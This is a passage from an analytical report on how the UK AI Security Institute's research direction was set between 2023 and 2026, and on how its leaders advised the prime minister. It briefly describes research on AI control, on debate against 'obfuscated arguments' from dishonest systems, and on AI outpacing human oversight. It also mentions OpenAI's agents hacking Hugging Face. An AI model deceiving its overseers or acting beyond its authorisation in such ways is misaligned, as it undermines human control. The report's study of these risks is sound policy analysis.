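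Most of the evidence comes from five decisions between 2023 and 2025. It is usually clear who announced them, but much less clear who first suggested them.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities, 2023

Rishi Sunak approved the decision to build evaluations of dangerous capabilities. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth described the mission as "given to us by the Prime Minister". That mission was to build a research team that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI.

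In May 2023, a month before the government announced Hogarth's appointment, Sunak persuaded three AI companies to accept testing, so the basic idea of testing was probably not Hogarth's. It may have come from Nitarshan Rajkumar, then DSIT's only frontier AI researcher. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on AI safety, but did not mention evaluations specifically.

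The mission did not specify which dangers to test for or how. In September the taskforce was still working out its research programme, with David Krueger's help. Hogarth had so far named only broad dangers, such as cyber and biological threats.

Outside partners then supplied much of the method. ARC Evals had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for the ability to copy themselves and adapt. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work with the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, had run the safety evaluation of the coding model Codex while at OpenAI. The Bletchley summit was eight weeks away, which gave the taskforce a strong reason to choose tests that others already knew how to run. Hogarth did not give this as a reason, but it would help explain why evaluations came before slower kinds of research.

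Ministers must at least have approved AISI's three priorities of evaluations, basic safety research and information exchange, whoever first drafted them. The priorities match the three functions in the policy paper that DSIT published in November 2023. Later summaries can give the wrong impression of who chose them. For example, *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a page by the technology trade association techUK, says that AISI set them itself.

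### Safety cases, 2024

The start of the safety-case work is the best evidence that a scientist could choose a new direction. Irving recalls that most of AISI's technical work was evaluations when he arrived in April 2024. He had made his whiteboard list of other topics before he took the job in December 2023. When he made the list, AISI was either still the taskforce or at most a few weeks old. AISI evidently wanted to hire him before it had decided what he should work on.

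Irving probably proposed safety cases himself, although he does not say they were on the whiteboard. In *Reflections on AISI* he writes that "we" started the Safety Case Team shortly after he joined, which does not make clear who had the idea. A new team needed posts and salaries, so Oliver Ilott, as director, or an official working for him must have agreed, but there is no public record of that agreement. Ministers probably did not have to make a new decision, because the founding paper already allowed AISI to do basic research on safety.

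The choice affected more than one team, because AISI began to use safety cases to decide what else to study. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, includes the example of a company that wants to let an AI agent work on its internal systems. To argue that the agent will not leak secrets, the company has to support three claims:

- The testers got the model to show how well it could steal data.
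- The defences work at least as well in real use as they did in the tests.
- The company was cautious when it used the test results to estimate the chance of a leak.

If the evidence for one of these claims is weak, researchers know what to investigate next. AISI wrote that this work helped it prioritise its experiments, so Irving's subject influenced the plans of teams he may never have managed.

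### The change of name, February 2025

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, approved the change from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute. His letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, is the clearest surviving example of a minister directing AISI's research. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any source, whether open or closed. He had also launched a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

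It is unclear who proposed the change. Kyle said it matched what the public expected of such an organisation, and pointed to 18 months of rising AI capabilities that mattered for national security. AISI measured such capabilities, so its results may have helped persuade him.

Officials usually draft letters like this one, and AISI's staff may have written parts of it. The letter includes a warning that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. That gave AISI ministerial support for research on alignment and on controlling AI systems, both of which Irving cared about. It is unclear whether he or anyone else at AISI asked for the warning.

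Kyle and Hogarth both played down the change. Kyle said AISI's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Hogarth said the focus "from the start has been on security", Fortune (2025) reported.

The documents from 2023 show this was only partly true. Security had been central from the beginning, but the taskforce had also recruited two people to design social evaluations, and the founding paper had included tests for bias and discrimination. Kyle's exclusion of bias therefore changed the remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned".

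Kyle's defence was that other parts of DSIT would deal with bias. They ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and worked on AI assurance, which checks that organisations use AI safely and responsibly. This made some sense, because bias affects ordinary software as well as frontier models, and researchers can usually study it without secret information. But AISI was the part of government that received new models before their release. If it didn't look for bias in them, the public would probably be using the models before any other British official could check.

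AISI still worked on more than crime and weapons after its name changed. Three months later, its research agenda included the effects of AI on people's beliefs and relationships. AISI had also begun work on "societal resilience", which covered changes in the job market and people relying too much on AI.

### The research agenda, May 2025

DSIT released the agenda on 6 May, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). AISI did not name the people who wrote or approved it. The agenda lists six areas of risk:

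- cyberattacks
- "dual-use" science, meaning research that can have both beneficial and harmful uses
- other crime
- AI systems that act without proper human oversight
- harm to society from the widespread use of AI
- the manipulation of people by AI

It also covers better ways to test models, and research on safeguards, control and alignment.

AISI's research teams probably wrote most of it, since ministers would hardly have chosen research problems as specific as those in the alignment chapter. That chapter relies on debate, Irving's proposal for supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other, and cites his 2018 paper on it. It describes work intended to solve the problem of "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest system quickly produces an argument so complicated that an honest one would need an impractically long time to refute it. It also describes plans to write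 a safety case for AI honesty that uses debate, and to look for a mathematical guarantee that training would produce honest systems.

Chris Summerfield's background in neuroscience also fits the chapter on human influence well. In one of its experiments, a game, a player chatted with another player, either a person or an AI, and tried to work out whether the other was lying. The chapter is unsigned, so his involvement is an inference from his field and his post.

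Ministers also influenced the agenda. It included Kyle's criminal misuse work, with the Home Office as a partner, and AISI was looking at ways to combat child sexual abuse material, one of the concerns in his letter. AISI wrote that it had changed its programme partly in response to "government and international priorities", and that these might lead it to add topics later.

AISI said it prioritised risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially if the most advanced AI made them worse. It also favoured solutions that a government-backed organisation was best placed to deliver. Many research programmes could meet these criteria, so the criteria do not show who ranked one subject above another.

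The agenda also omits details of the dual-use science work, and AISI said its research was too sensitive to publish in full. The intelligence and defence agencies may therefore have had more influence on the agenda than the public version suggests. Ilott, the director at the time, was the obvious person to approve it, and DSIT's officials or ministers probably saw it before publication.

### The Alignment Project, July 2025

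The Alignment Project funds alignment research outside AISI. It opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). AISI had been planning something similar since at least May, when it wrote in the research agenda that it would encourage outside work through grants and published lists of research problems.

Irving or AISI's other alignment researchers most likely suggested the project, since it was in their field, but this is an inference. A research leader could not have approved so much spending alone. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the UK government announced the fund, so senior officials and ministers must have accepted it. It is unclear who gave the final approval.

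Some of the money came from outside the government. The government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, lists supporters including Canada's AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and ARIA. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the fund reached more than £27 million. OpenAI therefore supplied a little under half of the fund's growth since its launch.

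By June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had awarded all of this funding to more than 60 teams, roughly £450,000 each. It offers up to £1 million to researchers from any discipline, though the grant notice allows the partners to consider larger projects.

AISI tests models made by two of these funders, Anthropic and OpenAI. A company could favour projects that help its products, or avoid ones that might show its approach to safety cannot work. The project's advisers included Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser, both independent of those companies, but also Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board. It is unclear how much influence the advisers or funders had over individual grants.

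Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November 2026 that AISI should not overstretch its technical staff by, for example, becoming a research funder, which it already was. Their concern is reasonable, because scientists who judge applications have less time to test models. But AISI could not have hired more than 60 extra research teams, and grants let it pay for ideas about safety outside the range AI companies were exploring, which Irving thought was too narrow.

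| Decision | Who suggested it | Who approved it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, 2023 | Unclear, probably before Hogarth arrived | Rishi Sunak | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Safety cases, 2024 | Probably Geoffrey Irving | Unclear, probably Oliver Ilott | Irving |
| Change of name and remit, 2025 | Unclear | Peter Kyle | Kyle |
| Research agenda, 2025 | Probably AISI's research teams | Unclear, but DSIT released it | AI Security Institute; techUK |
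| Alignment Project, 2025 | Probably AISI's alignment researchers | The government, though it is unclear which official or minister | Transformer |

### Research directors and the Research Unit

Several people at the AI Security Institute (AISI) decided how to turn ministers' instructions into experiments. Research directors set the aims of their own teams. When AISI advertised for another research director in August 2025, it let candidates propose a new team.

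The advert also shows the limits of their freedom. Somebody had already decided which three of the existing teams needed a senior leader.

Nate Burnikell probably had a large part in setting the research direction. As deputy director of the Research Unit, he "set research strategy" and led AISI's research and evaluation teams, according to his official UK government biography. He had also worked there longer than Irving. The biography does not date his time in the Research Unit, so it is hard to link him to particular decisions. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) names him as a contributor, along with Leung, Irving and Summerfield, so he was at least close to the technical work by December 2025.

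"Set research strategy" could mean that Burnikell chose the subjects, or that he turned the scientists' proposals into a plan with staff, deadlines and money. The second meaning seems more likely for a career civil servant who had moved to AI from other areas of policy. It also fits the 2025 advert, in which AISI said research directors would shape its overall strategy with Irving and Leung, and did not mention Burnikell. But neither source is good evidence of who made the final decisions, because official biographies often credit one person with shared work and job adverts tend to exaggerate how much influence a candidate will have.

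In practice the two kinds of authority would have been hard to separate. One question in the research agenda was whether people who take health or career advice from AI end up better or worse off. A research director could design a study of this, but a deputy director might have to move researchers from another project to staff it. If the other project mattered to the intelligence agencies, the director would probably have to decide whether to move them. Ministers might hear about the study only when it had a result.

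### Which models could AISI study?

AISI's scientists might also plan research that they then could not do, because they tested companies' models under voluntary agreements. The kind of access mattered as well as the number of models. Anyone with ordinary access to a chatbot can try to get round its safeguards, but AISI sometimes trains a model further to find the most it can do, and for some models this required special access to the company's tools. AISI also needed Anthropic's cooperation to test early versions of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for blocking harmful uses of its models. Time for testing before a release was limited, so AISI's researchers worked on methods they could adapt quickly to a new model.

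This arrangement worked well in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos but did not release it to the public because of its hacking abilities. According to The Indian Express, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

In September, however, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and the White House wanted American officials to review new models before AISI received them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request to secure American systems before allies received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Earlier that year, the US government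 had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard called it a change. That seems closer to AISI's experience, since AISI had received Mythos in April and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its September release. Both accounts could be true if American officials had already reviewed those two models.

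Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI regained its access after 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he was confident that AISI could test the latest models because of "the conversations we've had", apparently with the American government. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. It is therefore hard to say how much research the dispute delayed.

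Even after a complete loss of access, AISI's researchers could still have studied alignment theory, people's reactions to chatbots, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. If the American restrictions had lasted, AISI would probably have moved towards those subjects without anyone in London choosing to change direction.

Narayan had said in August that he would consider regulation to force companies to allow testing before release if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. A law would give AISI more power over companies, but might not settle a dispute like the one in September. If the US government told an American company to withhold a model and the UK government told it to hand the model over, the company would have to disobey one of them or keep the model out of Britain.

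### Did ministers, scientists or officials decide?

Ministers had the most visible power. Sunak gave the taskforce its mission, and Kyle removed one subject and created a team for another. Ministers could still give AISI new tasks in December 2026, when 10 Downing Street promised in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think only a political decision could widen AISI's remit to include support for Britain's AI testing industry.

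But ministers mostly chose subjects and left the methods to others. In his letter, Kyle gave an instruction to test models from any source, but he did not say how to test them or which abilities to measure first. There is also no sign that a minister asked for safety cases or for research on debate, which took up the time of some of AISI's most senior scientists. Ministers therefore cannot have set the whole research direction unless they gave many more instructions in private.

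The scientists had more control over these details, and sometimes over whole areas of work. A scientist started the work on safety cases, which then spread to several teams. But the scientists could not continue work on a subject that ministers had ruled out. It is unclear whether any of them objected to dropping bias as a subject. Hogarth, their chair, publicly defended the institute's new name.

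There is least evidence about the officials, although they had strong practical powers. According to *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint, AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025. Ministers and the Treasury would have agreed the total, but somebody inside AISI had to divide it between teams. For example, an official could change AISI's research without changing its published priorities by giving the cyber team ten new posts and the alignment team none.

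AISI has not published a list of rejected projects or staff numbers by team over several years, either of which would show how far officials used this power. Burnikell's biography supports the idea that officials did more than administer the scientists' decisions, but it does not show that he overruled them. Officials probably had more influence than the documents suggest, because decisions about staff and money are rarely made public.

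### Has anyone contradicted Irving?

The argument that scientists had real freedom depends heavily on Irving, who had reasons to be positive. He wrote his 2024 account to attract recruits. When he wrote again in 2026, he was looking for a successor, planned to keep advising AISI, and was about to start a non-profit in a field that AISI funds.

No current or former AISI staff member appears to have publicly contradicted him about who chose the research. This is only weak support for his account, because civil servants have a duty of confidentiality and researchers who leave may still want grants or work from AISI. Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury left or withdrew early, but the publicly stated reasons were other work rather than disagreements about direction.

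The best evidence against a wholly favourable account is in Irving's own essay. He admits there was some "government friction", and he says officials gave AISI more freedom as it produced results, which implies it had less at the start. He also writes that after 2024 the range of safe and useful actions open to society seemed to shrink before growing again, though he gives no cause. Kyle's change of remit happened during that period, but so did many other events in AI policy.

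Among outside critics, Birtwistle objected to what ministers had removed from AISI's work, and TIME reported that officials had put good relations with companies ahead of deeper access to their models. Neither criticism conflicts with Irving's claim that he could choose his own topics. But Irving was one of AISI's most senior scientists, and he worked on catastrophic risks, which ministers wanted AISI to study. A junior researcher, or someone who had come to work on bias, could have had much less freedom.

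## How did the institute's leaders advise the prime minister?

Most of the advice from the AI Security Institute (AISI) probably reached the prime minister through its department's ministers, but some people with posts at AISI also advised No. 10 on AI directly. Jade Leung, who had the strongest position of this kind, was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI from August 2025 to September 2026. Two months after she gave up both jobs, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and his colleague Nate Burnikell wrote directly to Andy Burnham, who had the letter published the next day.

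### Through ministers or straight to No. 10

If AISI found that a new model could carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, the director would normally send a written briefing through senior officials to the AI minister or the secretary of state, who would decide whether the prime minister needed to know. Each person along the way could check the claim and weigh it against other aims, such as good relations with the company that made the model. But the warning might lose urgency or arrive late.

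Burnham strengthened this route after taking office in July 2026 by letting the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend cabinet. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he told MPs in November that he "had to be persuaded" to do this but was now "extremely relieved" that he had, because Narayan had greatly improved the government's understanding of AI.

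Matt Clifford was the first to advise the prime minister directly. In 2023 he was Rishi Sunak's joint representative for the Bletchley summit and vice-chair of AISI's advisory board. From January 2025 he advised Keir Starmer on AI one day a week. He left at the end of July 2025 for personal reasons, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). The register of his interests gives January 2026 as the end of the role, probably because his term was due to end then. Clifford did not manage anyone at AISI, so he depended on its staff to tell him what they had found.

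Clifford's next job, a lobbying role at Anthropic, showed one risk of using outside advisers. In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the job. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she objected to his plan to stay on as chair of the research funder ARIA, calling it "a clear conflict of interest". She did not ask about AISI, although it tests Anthropic's models. It is unclear whether Clifford was still on AISI's advisory board when he took the job.

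### What did Leung's second job give AISI?

Leung took over from Clifford in August 2025. As adviser, she reported directly to Starmer and to Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, and split her time between No. 10 and AISI. Unlike Clifford, she led AISI's technical staff, so she could tell the prime minister what a test had found and how far to trust the result.

Because Leung held both posts, AISI could act faster and with more influence. She could raise a worrying result with the prime minister without waiting for a briefing to pass through the department, and she could ask him to speak to a company's chief executive if the company was refusing to share a model. AISI could also learn early what No. 10 wanted to know. There is little public evidence of how Leung used the arrangement. She still held both posts when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, for example, but it is unclear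 whether she helped to restore AISI's access.

For more than a year, AISI had only part of its most senior technical manager's time, because she was also advising the prime minister. The government did not publish how she divided her week, but the advisory job covered much more than safety. Markson reported that it included helping Britain to benefit from AI and supporting economic growth. When she stepped down, the Cabinet Office quoted Narayan crediting her with an AI deal between Britain and Ukraine, and with setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government makes it easier to build data centres. Neither had much to do with testing models. The department also described her two posts as "full-time roles", probably meaning that together they filled her working week.

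The two jobs could also conflict. As CTO she was supposed to find dangers in companies' models, and as adviser to help the economy grow, partly through investment in AI. A prime minister might value an adviser who understood both aims. But if she recommended a mild response to a bad test result, the prime minister could not easily tell whether her reason was weak evidence or concern for investment.

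### A CTO with better access than her director

Adam Beaumont, who became interim director soon after Leung's appointment to No. 10, does not appear to have had similar access to the prime minister. He was responsible for AISI's budget and security, and normally had to send his advice through the department.

Leung's post at No. 10 gave her no formal authority over Beaumont, but officials find it hard to ignore a colleague who speaks to the prime minister. This could have caused trouble if the two disagreed, for example over which team should get more staff. Leung could have mentioned her concern to the prime minister, whose interest would have put pressure on Beaumont even without an instruction. Beaumont would have had to make his case through Oliver Ilott, the director general above him, and the permanent secretary.

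Outsiders also had trouble telling which of her two roles she was speaking in. In May 2026 she said that the speed of AI compared with governments kept her up at night. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper that carried the New York Times feature on AISI, gave both her titles alongside the remark. The remark could have been AISI's assessment, advice she had given Starmer, or her personal opinion.

There is no public sign of a dispute between Leung and Beaumont. They already seemed to share some of AISI's management, and Ilott had worked closely with her when he was director, which probably helped.

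It is unclear whether Burnham has appointed the new adviser the Cabinet Office promised in September. 10 Downing Street's account of his 30 November warning about AI mentioned his conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies but no adviser. The omission may mean the post was still empty, but it is weak evidence, since advisers often work without public credit.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

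De Zoete and Burnikell's four-page letter was dated Sunday, the day before Burnham was due to appear in front of senior MPs. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they drew on three years of AISI research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations.

They began with what AI companies were already doing. The companies were "now using AI to build their next models", they wrote, and there was evidence that this was speeding up development, as quoted by Self (2026), in *Burnham*, a report for Politics.co.uk. Inc. Russia gives some of the figures behind this claim:

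- At Anthropic, the company's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.
- At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day. At the start of the year it had been about half a day.
- In September, OpenAI's researchers used agents so heavily that, at the prices outside customers pay, the bill would have been about twice the researchers' own pay, excluding shares.

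These figures are good evidence that companies use AI far more than before, but weaker evidence that research has sped up, because an agent can do six days of work that a researcher then discards. Much of the data also came from the companies' own assessments. Anthropic had not reported any fully autonomous development of a new model.

AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. These findings support the claim of rapid progress, but only in one field, and they do not show that AI's work on its own development caused the acceleration.

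De Zoete and Burnikell's main concern in the letter was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable one, which then builds the next. Progress that used to take years might then take much less time. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI could do it without any human involvement. They wrote that shortages of computing power and new training data could slow it down, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

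They thought partial automation was dangerous too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. Any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies were also using their best models internally for months before release, and might never release some of them, so governments could be late to learn what AI could do. That is a particular problem for AISI, which does much of its testing shortly before a model's release.

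De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain" about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" those techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

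Finally, they warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had started. This is a sensible reason to prepare early, because a government that waits for proof could act too late. But it also makes the claim hard to test, since a lack of clear evidence would be consistent with either an approaching acceleration or none.

The letter included a proposal for voluntary standards, which AISI planned to publish in draft within weeks. The standards would cover how companies monitor their most advanced models, how open they are about automated research, and how they manage risk. At the time, each developer decided for itself how much danger was acceptable, and outsiders often could not check whether it was keeping to its own limits.

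### How Burnham used the letter

On the afternoon of 30 November, Burnham made his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the MPs who chair the other select committees. He read parts of the letter aloud. No. 10 published the full letter that same afternoon, and AISI posted it on its website.

LBC reported that the passages Burnham read included both uses of "highly uncertain". He seems to have changed one claim slightly, perhaps by accident. In LBC's account, he said there was evidence that companies' use of AI to build models was "an accelerating development", which means that the practice is spreading. Self quotes the letter without the word "an", which gives the more important claim that the practice is making AI development faster.

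Reports differ on who said that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times, using a Reuters report, credits AISI with writing it. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, attributes the words to Burnham. He may have been quoting the letter without making that clear.

The prime minister's own language was stronger than the passages he read. He told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could become a technology that caused significant harm, but said he did not want to be alarmist. He used the warning to support a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a "Manchester Compact" that he hoped the G20 countries would agree in 2027. The compact would commit them to human control of AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI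 away from people who would misuse it. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

He also spoke about a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said was "enabled using AI tools". The attack made the subject feel urgent, but it showed people misusing AI, which is a different danger from AI systems that build their own successors. That evening he sent the committee a two-page follow-up letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

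In the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell probably put in writing what they had already told Burnham, in a form he could use in public. The letter probably did not produce these policies, since No. 10 could hardly have planned a cabinet committee and a G20 campaign overnight. Burnham had been talking to AISI in the days before, and on the Saturday he had also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

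AISI's advice over a longer period may have mattered more. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for the incoming prime minister. By November, Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since he took office. But Narayan, the companies and the events of that autumn could also have changed his mind.

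### Why publish officials' advice?

Civil servants' advice to ministers is normally confidential. This lets officials tell ministers unwelcome things without embarrassing them, and helps officials work for the next government without seeming attached to the last one's policies. Officials cannot publish their advice just because they think the public should see it, and the Freedom of Information Act allows departments to withhold much of it.

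Scientific advice is the main exception. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government published papers and minutes from its scientific advisory group, and its chief medical officer explained the evidence at press conferences. The November letter was similar because it was mostly a technical judgement about what AI could do. But neither de Zoete nor Burnikell was a career scientist, so readers had to trust the AISI researchers whose work the letter summarised.

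The letter does not show that AISI's leaders can speak freely. Burnham asked them to publish it, and it supported what he was about to announce. He could have kept it private if they had told him his plans were inadequate. It is also unclear whether they gave him further advice that was secret or more critical.

AISI's leaders could gain more money and influence from a prime minister who took their subject seriously. Their claims are therefore worth checking, though the prospect of gain probably wasn't why they wrote. The Budget had already put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

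### Who speaks for AISI?

Ministers usually speak to MPs on AISI's behalf. In February 2025, Kyle explained AISI's change of name and remit to MPs. After OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, Onwurah sent her questions about Britain's safety rules to Narayan, not to de Zoete. The Cabinet Office answered for AISI when Anthropic withheld its model in September. MPs on Byrne's committee had waited almost two months for AISI to confirm a meeting, but the prime minister gave the Liaison Committee AISI's view of recursive self-improvement a day after AISI's directors wrote to him.

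The November letter was unusual because serving officials gave AISI's assessment under their own names. Press reports and AISI's website name only de Zoete and Burnikell as the letter's authors, although Ian Hogarth, the chair, had a direct line to the prime minister in 2023. Self calls Burnikell AISI's "director of research". If that is his real title, he may be doing much of the chief research officer job that AISI had advertised, which would explain why he signed a letter about the science.

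Burnham's new cabinet committee could give AISI's directors a regular way to advise him, since AISI is now part of the department that supports such committees. No. 10 has not said whether the directors will attend. Cabinet committee papers are normally confidential, so the public may see less of AISI's advice.
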